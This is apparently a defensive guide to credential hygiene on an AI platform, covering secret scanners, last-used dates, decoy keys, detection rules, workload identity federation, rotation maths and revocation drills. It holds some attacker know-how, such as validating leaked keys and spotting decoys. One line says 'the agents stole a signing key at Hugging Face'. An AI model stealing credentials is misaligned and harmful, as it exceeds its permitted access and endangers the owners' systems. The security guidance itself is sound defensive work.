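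In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran TruffleHog on recorded visits to about 10 million websites. TruffleHog found about 2 million possible credentials for 14 services, of which 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Of these candidates, 1.9 million were flagged as GitHub tokens because the pattern matched almost any forty-digit hash, and only 119 of them worked. Telegram's tokens have a much more distinctive format, and 85% of the Telegram candidates worked.

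A key that fails the check isn't always a false positive. Demir and colleagues attribute the failures for services such as AWS and Stripe to real keys that somebody had already disabled or replaced. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* advises owners of inactive secrets to make sure nobody misused them earlier.

Scanners also miss working keys. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on 194 known credentials in web applications. The scanner with the best overall result found 77.8% of the credentials, and 86.3% of its reports were correct. Another scanner produced 1,402 false positives.

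The text around a key can also affect whether a scanner finds it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested scanners on generated keys placed in different surroundings. Mishra's own scanner recognised at least 99.76% of them in ten contexts, but only 52.33% when the key ended in a hyphen. Few real keys end that way, so the fault has less effect in practice. It affects about one in 64 tokens of one common format and none of another. Gitleaks, a popular scanner, missed most types of credential when an unexpected character followed them. TruffleHog had neither problem but recognised the fewest types.

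A scanner can only search the files it is given. In the website study, 62% of the exposures in JavaScript, the code that runs in visitors' browsers, appeared only in the compiled files that developers' tools produce for publication, so a scan of the source code would have missed them. Tom should therefore scan what the company publishes as well as what its staff write, including software images and saved notebooks.

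### Testing keys that belong to somebody else

A company can check its own keys with little risk, but a researcher who tests a stranger's key is logging in without permission, which may be illegal in some countries even if the researcher changes nothing.

Without the check, however, Demir and colleagues would have had some 2 million strings to warn people about, nearly all of them harmless. They contacted the organisations behind the working keys, and about half of the exposed credentials were gone within two weeks. They had read the code of each check beforehand, and they used only the status code of the reply because some services have no request as harmless as the one for AWS. The check for Stripe, a payment company, for example, went to the endpoint for customers' charges.

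*The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive data in public web addresses, used none of the API keys it found. This avoided the ethical problem of using other people's keys, but left it unknown which keys worked. Testing a stranger's key seems defensible if the researcher learns only whether it works and then warns the owner. GitHub offers this check to owners as part of its scanning service. According to *Validity checks*, GitHub sends the secret to its issuer and chooses the least intrusive requests, which return no personal information.

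### What "last used" means

An inventory lists every account and key, with its owner and purpose. Cloud providers can supply a list of accounts and keys with the date each was last used, but someone at the company has to add the owner and purpose. The list also leaves out accounts inside other products, such as MLflow user accounts or the McHire test account.

Last-use dates mean different things across cloud platforms. The table draws on AWS's *AccessKeyLastUsed*, AWS's guide to refining permissions, Google Cloud's *View recent usage for service accounts and keys* and Microsoft's *signInActivity resource type*. Microsoft Entra is the identity service behind Azure.

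| Record | What the date means | How far back it goes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Latest use, with the service and region | 22 April 2015 | All earlier uses |
| AWS user or role, by service | Latest attempt, even if AWS refused it | At least 400 days | Which files the identity read |
| Google Cloud service account or key | Day of the latest call, even if it failed | The start date shown with each result | Some key types, and Google services outside Google Cloud |
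| Entra user, sign-ins by programs on the user's behalf | Latest attempt, even if it failed | May 2020 | What the program did afterwards |

For machine identities, which Entra calls service principals, Microsoft's *servicePrincipalSignInActivity resource type* gives a separate date of last use, though Microsoft does not support using this interface in production. Microsoft keeps the detailed logs behind Entra's dates for only 7 to 30 days, depending on the customer's licence, so an administrator may know that an account signed in months ago but not be able to find out what it did.

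A recent last-used date doesn't prove that anyone needs the account. Failed attempts count as use, so a thief who tries an abandoned account can make it look active, and a researcher checking whether the credential still works may do the same. The date on Marek's key shows that it was used last night, but not whether the sales import or Marek made the request.

An old date doesn't prove that the account is unnecessary, either. Microsoft's *How to detect and investigate inactive user accounts* calls 90 to 180 days a reasonable limit for many organisations, but notes that people go on holiday. It tells administrators to ask whether the person still works there and still needs the access. Google Cloud's *Tools to understand service account usage* describes a list of service accounts with no recorded use for 90 days, and advises checking a second set of records before deleting any, because the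 list doesn't capture every kind of use.

### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

The same records can reveal accounts with more permissions than they need. A tool lists everything an identity is allowed to do, removes what it has done over some period, and reports the rest as unused. AWS offers analyzers that do this continuously, and Google recommends narrower roles.

On AWS, the record of individual actions covers management tasks, such as creating or deleting a bucket, but not reading or writing the files inside. Tom can see from it that the sales import uses storage, but not that it writes to only one folder. To see that, he needs the bucket's access logs, which he has to switch on beforehand. The record also omits PassRole, the permission to assign a role to a program or machine, so Tom has to check it by hand.

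Counting unused permissions is a poor way to rank accounts by risk. An identity that uses three of its 300 permissions to view settings may be less dangerous than one that uses nine of ten, if the tenth lets it rewrite a program that runs with an administrator role. Tom therefore also has to map which roles each identity can reach, round by round, as in the Sysdig case. Some tools help. Google Cloud, for example, flags service accounts that can act as an account in another project.

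### Six accounts at the bakery company

Suppose Tom reviews six AWS identities on 31 December. The dates come from AWS and the folder details from the buckets' logs. The last column covers the 400 days before the review.

| Identity | Age | Last use | Permissions granted | Permissions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | 6 years | 5 years ago | Everything | None |
| Marek's key, used by the sales import | 4 years | Last night | Read and write every bucket, start machines | Write to the sales folder |
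| Monthly retraining key | 3 years | 30 days ago | Read sales, write models, change the message function | Read sales, write models |
| User left from a Bedrock trial | 10 months | 10 months ago | Run any Bedrock model | Run one model |
| Emergency administrator role | 3 years | Over 400 days ago | Everything | None |
| Quarterly training role | 2 years | 91 days ago | Read sales, write models, start one type of GPU machine | All three |

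Tom ranks them by what a thief could do, and by whether anyone needs the access:

1. **The root key** comes first. It can do everything, nobody has used it for five years, and no program depends on it. Tom disables it the same day.
2. **Marek's key** is the most urgent of those still in use, because a former employee may have a copy. Disabling it would stop the import, so Tom first cuts its permissions to writing in the sales folder. He then prepares a replacement.
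3. **The monthly retraining key** looks modest, but it can change the message function, to which Tom has since given a role with access to every file. The retraining job has never changed the function, so Tom removes the permission and leaves the rest.
4. **The Bedrock user** can't touch the company's data but could run up a very large bill. Ines confirms that the trial is over, and Tom disables the user.
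5. **The emergency role** is supposed to be idle. Tom keeps it, checks who can take it on, and sets an alarm for any use.
6. **The quarterly training role** stays exactly as it is. It last ran on 1 October and will run again tomorrow. Tom records Ines as its owner and notes the schedule, so that nobody removes it later.

A rule against anything idle for 90 days would have disabled the quarterly role the day before its next run. A comparison over the past 90 days would have been just as misleading, because it would have shown all three of the role's permissions as unused.

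### Decoy keys and billing alarms

Reviews find weak credentials before anyone steals them, but a platform's operators also need to notice when somebody uses a stolen one. A decoy key is a working credential that gives access to nothing of value and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Thinkst Canary, which supplies decoy AWS keys, suggests leaving them in private code or on a developer's computer. Its alerts arrive 2 to 30 minutes after use because they pass through Amazon's logging system.

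Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had planted decoy keys among the secrets of its code projects to raise an alarm if anyone used them. An intruder stole the secrets and ran TruffleHog to see which ones worked. This set off the alarm, and the decoy key's location showed the company where the intruder had got in.

Decoy credentials fail if the thief recognises them or never finds them. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, showed that the TruffleHog scanner could identify one free service's decoy keys from the AWS accounts they belonged to, without using the keys. Paid and self-hosted decoys were not affected. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, ran decoy AI servers, including imitations of MLflow and Jupyter, for eight weeks. They recorded 24,192 requests, but nobody used any of the planted credentials.

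A billing alarm can reveal a thief's activity however they got in, but charges usually take hours to appear. The alarm is also little help against someone who copies data, because copying adds almost nothing to the bill.

### Rules that look for suspicious sequences

Monitoring software can search the audit log for actions that are harmless alone but suspicious together. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* flags cases where someone uses a long-lived key to list the models on Bedrock and then successfully run one within 15 minutes. The rule runs every ten minutes. Most legitimate programs use roles for this instead of long-lived keys, so the combination is unusual. Elastic lists an engineer trying out models as the likely false alarm.

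A thief who takes a role's temporary credentials will not trigger it, and neither will one who tries a model without listing any first. Other rules cover different signs:

- Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* (2024) describes an intruder who tried to list stored secrets and backup vaults in 17 AWS regions in under a minute. The company suggests alerts for such bursts and for sudden increases in refused requests.
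- Google Cloud can report any action by a service account that has been inactive for more than 180 days, but only to organisations on its more expensive security plans.
- Datadog's *TruffleHog user agent observed in AWS* looks for the scanner's validity check. Red Canary credits detection of TruffleHog with giving one customer a 28-day head start before the Salesloft Drift supply chain attack became public.

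### How quickly thieves find a leaked key

Entro, a company that sells protection for machine identities, deliberately leaked AWS keys to see what would happen. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes the experiment, which GBHackers (2025) covered in March. The researchers set up separate AWS environments and posted working keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. They limited the keys' permissions so that nobody could run a model, and logged the time, source, software and action of every attempt to use them.

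The first attempt to use the published credentials came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Most requests came from scripts, but some came from a web browser, which suggests a person was looking around. One intruder first checked how much the account was spending. Another made nine requests to find out which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, and all failed.

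Elastic's rule would probably have missed these intruders because it requires a successful model call, and the intruder who looked up the models used a different request from the one the rule matches. A rule based on the common AWS request that TruffleHog uses to check a key would have missed them too, since Entro never saw that request.

Cabra doesn't give the number of keys, so the average may rest on only a few. The first person to try a key may also not have been a thief. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but almost all were triggered by a single company.

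How quickly attackers use an exposed key depends on where it was posted. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a test by the firm Clutch Security. Attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and keys from Pastebin and the Python package site PyPI within hours. They took one to five days to use keys from GitLab, Reddit and several other sites, and nobody used the keys on the package site npm.

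### The same tools on both sides

Attackers use the same methods because they also have to find a few working credentials among many useless ones. A stranger can find a forgotten notebook from the same port numbers and page titles that Tom uses, and can run TruffleHog's check to separate live keys from dead ones. Tom has the advantage of seeing the inventory, the logs and the full list of permissions before an attack, while an intruder has to discover them from inside and leaves traces in the process.

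How fast Tom must act depends on who else can see the weakness. If a key is on a public website, nobody can count on reading an alert before an attacker first tests it. A decoy's alarm can take half an hour to arrive, and Help Net Security reports that attackers often moved before AWS's own warnings arrived. AWS may quarantine the key much later. In a 2024 experiment by the security firm Permiso, AWS warned the company on the day the key leaked but restricted the key only weeks later, according to SC Media. Software therefore has to disable such keys automatically, and scanning files before anyone publishes them is better still. If the thief waits before using the key, as one did for four days in October, a person can still prevent most of the cost.

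The owner of an open server has a little longer to secure it. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoys received their first requests within hours, but many of the visitors belonged to known scanning services, and 71% of all visitors sent only one request. Tom should still test for default logins before he connects a server to the internet, because he can't tell which visitor will try the password. A role with more permissions than it needs on a private machine can't be seen from outside, so he can review it during normal working hours, but he has to finish before somebody gets in.

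## Managing an account from creation to removal

Tom's review would have been shorter if every account had started with an owner and an end date. The Bedrock user on his list remained for most of a year after its trial ended because nobody had set a date for removing it. Suppose the bakery company needs three new accounts in January. Lena joins as an analyst until 30 June. Ines sets up a weekly job that trains a model for cake sales. A consultancy will check the forecasts against past sales until 31 March.

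### Three accounts from first day to last

| Stage | Lena | Cake-model job | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Ines owns the account, which ends on 30 June | Ines owns it, and it lapses each quarter unless she renews it | Tom owns it, and it ends on 31 March |
| Permissions | Read sales, write to her own folder | Read cake sales, write one model | Read a copy of the sales figures it has to check |
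| Login | Single sign-on and a second factor | Temporary credentials from a role | A role that the consultancy's cloud account can take on |
| Quarterly review | Does Lena still do this work? | Does anybody still use the model? | Is the check still going on? |
| Renewal | With a new contract | When Ines confirms the need | With a new contract |
| Disabling | On her last day | When the project ends | When the contract ends |
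| Deletion | Three months later | Three months later | Once the consultancy has deleted its copies |

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems that many companies also use. Its AC-2 control covers accounts. According to G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, organisations must assign account managers and require approval for each new account. In a company of a dozen people, two employees can approve each other's requests, so that each has to explain to someone why the account should exist.

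CIS asks for a list of all accounts with each person's name, username, department, and start and stop dates. For service accounts, the list must give the purpose, a review date and the department that owns the account. The department remains when its staff leave, but a reminder sent to a department may not reach any specific person. Tom therefore also lists Ines, and a second person in case Ines leaves.

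Lena's contract has an end date, but the cake job could run for years, so its access lapses each quarter unless Ines renews it. On AWS, Tom can write the expiry date into the policy itself, so the permissions stop even if everyone has forgotten the job. The reminder should reach Ines a couple of weeks before that date, because if she overlooks it, a job she still needs will stop.

CIS recommends a second factor for remote access, for administrator accounts and for applications that outsiders can reach. Single sign-on gives Tom one place to disable Lena's company login on 30 June, but this has no effect on services that keep their own passwords. If the experiment tracker is one of them, her first password there should be random, so that she doesn't start with a known default, and Tom has to disable that account separately. He also has to replace any secret she shared with colleagues, such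 as Ray's cluster token, because she may have kept a copy.

A quarterly review can leave an unneeded account open for three months, so Tom also has to hear about changes as they happen. The current revision of AC-2 requires organisations to notify account managers when somebody leaves or moves, or when an account is no longer needed, according to Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*.

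When a vendor's contract ends, CIS suggests deactivating the vendor's accounts, stopping the flow of data and securely disposing of the data the vendor holds. Tom can do the first two himself, but he has to trust the consultancy to dispose of the data, which is a good reason to give it only the figures it needs.

### How a job can prove where it runs

A role gives the cake job temporary credentials for AWS, but a model provider outside AWS doesn't accept them, so the note-reading program still stores an API key for the hosted model. Workload identity federation makes that key unnecessary because the provider agrees in advance to trust proofs of identity from the cloud where the program runs.

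Suppose the hosted model is one of Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three things that Tom has to set up first. He registers AWS as an issuer whose signatures Anthropic should accept, creates a service account for the program, and writes a rule that connects the two. The rule might accept only proofs that name the note-reader's own role. After that, the program gets access in five steps:

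1. The program asks AWS for an identity token, a short signed statement of the role it runs under.
2. It sends this token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against AWS's public keys and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. By default it works for up to an hour, and Tom can set any limit from 60 seconds to 24 hours.
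5. The program sends the access token with its requests and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

Nobody has to store or renew a key, and a thief who copies the program's code won't find one. The access token can last at most twice the proof's remaining lifetime, unless that would be under a minute. For example, a proof with ten minutes left yields a token that lasts at most twenty minutes.

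Anthropic opened workload identity federation to all customers in June 2026, as it announced in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation* describe much the same token exchange.

Tom has to write the rule as carefully as a permission. GitHub signs identity tokens for jobs that anyone runs there, so a rule that accepted every token from GitHub would let strangers in. Google Cloud lets customers add a condition that admits only chosen identities, and OpenAI advises matching exact values instead of broad patterns.

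### Where federation falls short

Many older tools can send only a fixed password or key. For these, Google Cloud's *Authenticate workloads and devices* suggests a token broker, a service that accepts another kind of proof, such as a certificate, and helps the tool exchange it for a short-lived token. The company must then run and protect one more service.

An old key can also remain in use after the switch. In Anthropic's software, an API key left in a program's settings takes priority over federation without any warning, so Tom may believe he has switched while the program still uses the key. (OpenAI's coding tool Codex gives federation priority.) Anthropic tells customers to set up federation beside the key, remove the key everywhere, check which one the program uses, and then delete the key in their account. If a customer skips the last step, the key stays in the account as a dormant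 credential.

Outside vendors have to support federation too. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, offers it only on business and enterprise plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*. Many other connections depend on tokens that the vendor stores. In June 2026 an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to insert code into the integration service of Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says the code collected tokens for other companies' services, including refresh tokens for Salesforce. A thief with a refresh token can obtain new access tokens, so the short life of each access token gives little protection.

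A week-long training job that renews each one-hour token two minutes early will use about 174 tokens. OpenAI supplies no refresh tokens for this, so the job has to repeat the exchange with a valid proof every time. If it received only one proof at the start, it will lose access once that proof has expired and it needs another token.

Token renewal can also fail. Anthropic's software first tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If it can't reach the service, it keeps using the old token, but it reports an error if it still has no new one 30 seconds before expiry. A 90-second outage that starts when renewal is due can therefore interrupt a run, so runs should retry and save their progress regularly. Many runs avoid most of the problem because they need access only twice, to fetch the data and to save the model.

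Federation helps least against an intruder inside the running job, who can request tokens just as the program does. *AWS Security Digest #260* mentions a proxy for AI agents that partly addresses this problem. The agent holds only a fake AWS key, and the proxy checks each request, signs it with the real credentials and records it. A thief can't use the fake key anywhere else, but an intruder who stays on the machine can still make any request the proxy permits.

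Anthropic also warns that federation is only as secure as the service that signs the proofs. Anyone who steals that service's signing key can forge proofs, and the agents stole a signing key at Hugging Face.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

Suppose an owner replaces a key every time it reaches age L, and a thief copies it at a random moment. If the key is then t old, the thief has L − t left. All ages from 0 to L are equally likely, so the average age is L/2, and

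average time left = L − L/2 = L/2

A 90-day key gives the thief 45 days on average, and a one-hour token gives 30 minutes.

The owner cares more about whether the thief can use the key at all. If the thief takes time d to first use it, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, or zero once d exceeds L. The table applies this to four delays from earlier cases: the fastest tests of decoy keys on Bedrock, the average in Entro's experiment, the quiet days before the bulk use in October, and how long the median working credential in The Stack had been public.

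| Delay before use | 90-day key | 12-hour session | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 17 minutes | Almost 100% | 98% | 72% |
| 4 days | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 784 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing a key every 90 days does almost nothing to stop a fast thief. The intruder in the Sysdig case needed eight minutes to become administrator, and even a one-hour token, stolen at a random moment in its life, would have lasted that long 87% of the time. Tom could choose Anthropic's minimum token lifetime of 60 seconds, but a thief who needs ten seconds would still succeed five times in six, and the program would have to renew its token constantly. Narrow permissions and spending caps protect better against thieves this fast than a shorter lifetime does.

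Replacing keys regularly works well against old copies. If the owners of the keys in public training data had replaced them every 90 days, nearly all those keys would have stopped working long before Truffle Security tested them. Regular replacement also shuts out a thief who copied a key once and returns occasionally to use it.

Leaks don't always happen at a random moment. A developer who pastes a new key into public code leaks it on its first day, with nearly all of its lifetime L left. A thief who can still read the place where the program stores its key will also take the replacement key.

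### Routine changes for people and for programs

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from making people change their passwords at regular intervals, but require a forced change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. Intercede, which sells login technology, says that people required to make regular changes make minimal ones, such as adding a number or symbol at the end, which attackers can easily guess. The stolen Paradox password that seemed to contain a date may have been changed in this way.

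The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2025), which applies to companies that handle payment cards, still requires password changes every 90 days, but only where a password is the sole authentication factor. Even then, companies can instead assess each account's security continuously. A company that wants to follow both documents can therefore give everybody a second factor and not require scheduled password changes.

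NIST's guidelines concern people, so they don't settle how often to replace a program's key. A program doesn't have to remember its key, and forty new random characters are as hard to guess as the previous forty, so the argument against routine changes based on human habits doesn't apply. PCI's guidance says routine changes give criminals less time to crack a password, but nobody is going to crack a random AWS key even in 90 years. Routine changes do limit how long a stolen copy works, but that benefit has to be worth the risk of breaking a program at each change.

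In its benchmark for AWS accounts, CIS recommends replacing access keys at least every 90 days, as Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* sets out. The owner creates a second key, moves every program to it, checks when the old key was last used, then deactivates the old key and deletes it. The rule makes sense for keys that a company can't yet do without, but a role or federation is better wherever the software supports it.

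### The periods in three standards

| | NIST SP 800-53 | CIS Controls 8.1 | PCI DSS 4.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive account | Disable after a period the organisation chooses | Disable or delete after 45 days, where the system supports it | Disable or remove within 90 days |
| Person who has left | Disable within a period the organisation chooses | Disable immediately | Revoke access immediately |
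| Default account or password | Supply a unique password, or change the default, before delivery and installation | Manage default accounts, for instance by disabling them | Change the password if the account is in use, otherwise disable or remove the account |

NIST leaves blanks in its text for each organisation to fill in. CSF Tools' *AC-2(3)* shows two in the rule on inactive accounts, for how long an account may stay idle and how quickly the organisation must then disable it. A Texas university chose 180 days and 24 hours, according to TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*. If Lena last logged in on 1 March, her account would close on 15 April under the CIS rule, by 30 May under PCI DSS and by 29 August under the university's rule.

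WithPCI's *8.2.6 Inactive user accounts are removed or disabled within 90 days*, an unofficial copy of the card industry's rule, advises disabling an account as soon as somebody begins a long leave instead of waiting 90 days. Tenable's *2.11 Ensure credentials unused for 45 days or more are disabled* explains that CIS applies its 45-day limit for AWS to both passwords and access keys.

NIST covers default passwords in control IA-5, not AC-2. IA-5's rule on delivery and installation, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, applies to developers and installers, while the CIS and PCI rules apply to the organisation that uses the product. The PCI rule has to name defaults specifically because a check of password strength can miss them. MLflow's old default, "password1234", meets the PCI standard's requirement of at least twelve characters with both letters and digits.

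It is harder to establish how much such rules reduce break-ins. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* lists AC-2 as a protection against attacks through default and other valid accounts, but this is specialists' judgement of what the control should stop and includes no count of break-ins. A simple comparison of companies would not settle the question either, because those that review their accounts every quarter probably also install updates promptly and watch their logs.

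There is better evidence that owners often fail to revoke keys. Identra's *What is workload identity federation?* cites a 2025 report by the security firm GitGuardian, which found that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 were still active. This doesn't show that disabling them would have prevented break-ins, because the attackers might have found another way in.

### The clean-up job at Lucidworks

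FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires providers to use automation to manage the lifecycle of all accounts, roles and groups (*Identity and Access Management*, 2026). Software can close Lena's account on her last day without anyone having to remember, but it can also remove access that somebody needs and cause an outage. This risk is the main objection to strict removal rules.

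Lucidworks (2026), which sells search software, described such a case in August. One of its regular background jobs looks for outdated connections between customers' applications and its login system. After a code change, the job could see only part of each customer's list of connections. From about 17:00 UTC on 5 August, it treated some active connections as outdated and recreated them with new credentials. Customers' programs still had the old credentials, which no longer worked. The error also cancelled tokens for chat widgets on customers' websites and for the collection of usage data.

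The failures came in irregular bursts, which made the cause hard to see. On 6 August Lucidworks closed an alert because one customer was sending invalid credentials, according to Lucidworks' *Potential Connected Search Service Disruption* (2026). The company hasn't linked that alert to the clean-up job, but a customer whose credentials the job had just cancelled would also have appeared to be sending invalid credentials. Lucidworks switched the job off late on 7 August, about 54 hours after the failures began, and installed a permanent fix on 12 August.

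Only a few search customers were affected, and Lucidworks says its standard search software falls back to simpler keyword matching when the AI service is unavailable. The company still had to issue new credentials and contact the customers about them.

Expiry dates can also cause failures. Nine days before the clean-up job went wrong, an expired certificate disrupted the same company's service for 65 minutes. Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026) reports that usage data customers sent during that time is permanently lost.

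### Disabling in stages

The objection is a good reason not to delete credentials without warning. It is a much weaker reason to keep them, because an administrator can disable a credential in a way that is easy to undo. Suppose Tom has given the nightly sales import its own role and now wants to get rid of Marek's old key:

1. He checks when the key was last in use, and tells Ines and anyone else who might depend on it the date on which he will disable it.
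2. On that date, a Tuesday morning when both of them are at work, he disables the key but doesn't delete it.
3. If a program fails, he switches the key back on, which takes about a minute. He now knows what was using it and can move that program to a role of its own.
4. If nothing fails, he waits for longer than the longest gap between runs of any job that might need the key. For a quarterly job that means more than 92 days. Then he deletes it.

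Deleting an AWS access key is the only step that can't be undone, because AWS shows the secret part of a key only once. CIS adds that organisations may need to disable people's accounts instead of deleting them, to preserve the record of who did what.

The job at Lucidworks skipped the reversible stage and replaced credentials at once, so support staff presumably couldn't just switch the old ones back on. A clean-up job can also be set to disable no more than a few credentials per run, and to stop if the list it receives is much shorter than the previous day's. Checking when each credential was last used, immediately before disabling it, would probably have prevented most of the damage, because customers' programs were using these credentials all the time. Lucidworks plans to limit how many credentials a single error can cancel and to notify affected customers more consistently.

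Staging is for credentials that seem unnecessary. If a key has leaked, Tom should disable it first and apologise to Ines afterwards.

### Practising an emergency revocation

Companies that revoke keys in a hurry often miss some. On 1 March 2026, Aqua Security revoked credentials after a break-in involving Trivy, its open-source security scanner. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated they still worked* reports that a token seen in the first attack reappeared in malicious activity on 19 March. Three days later, a service account that nobody had suspected touched 43 code projects in another organisation. The security firm CloudSEK estimates that one automation token stayed usable for about 20 days after the clean-up, though it calls this its own reconstruction.

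CIS recommends practising incident response at least once a year, including communication and decisions. A drill at the bakery company could take a morning. Ines tells Tom that a stranger has broken into the machine that runs the note-reading program, and starts a clock. Tom then has to:

1. list every credential the machine held or could request, and what each one opens, including other identities it can reach;
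2. disable them all, and reject the temporary credentials that the machine's role has already received;
3. look for users, keys and machines created since the supposed break-in;
4. give the program new credentials and check that the notes reach the model again;
5. try each old credential and confirm that it fails.

Aqua's revocation seems to have gone wrong at the first step, and the fifth would have revealed any token on the list that the revocation had missed. Tom should run the first drill on a copy of the program, because a mistake in the second step could stop the real one. According to WithPCI, the PCI DSS guidance warns that replacing the credentials of system accounts after a leak can be particularly difficult, and recommends tools such as password vaults, which keep the credentials in one place.

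Ines writes down when Tom finished the list, when the last credential stopped working and when the program was running again. If the last credential took two hours to stop working, the company can't expect to disable a stolen key in time to stop a thief who tries it within 17 minutes. If a vendor holds one of the keys, Tom needs a phone number that someone answers at night. The company should repeat the drill while Tom is on holiday to find out whether anyone else can log in as administrator.
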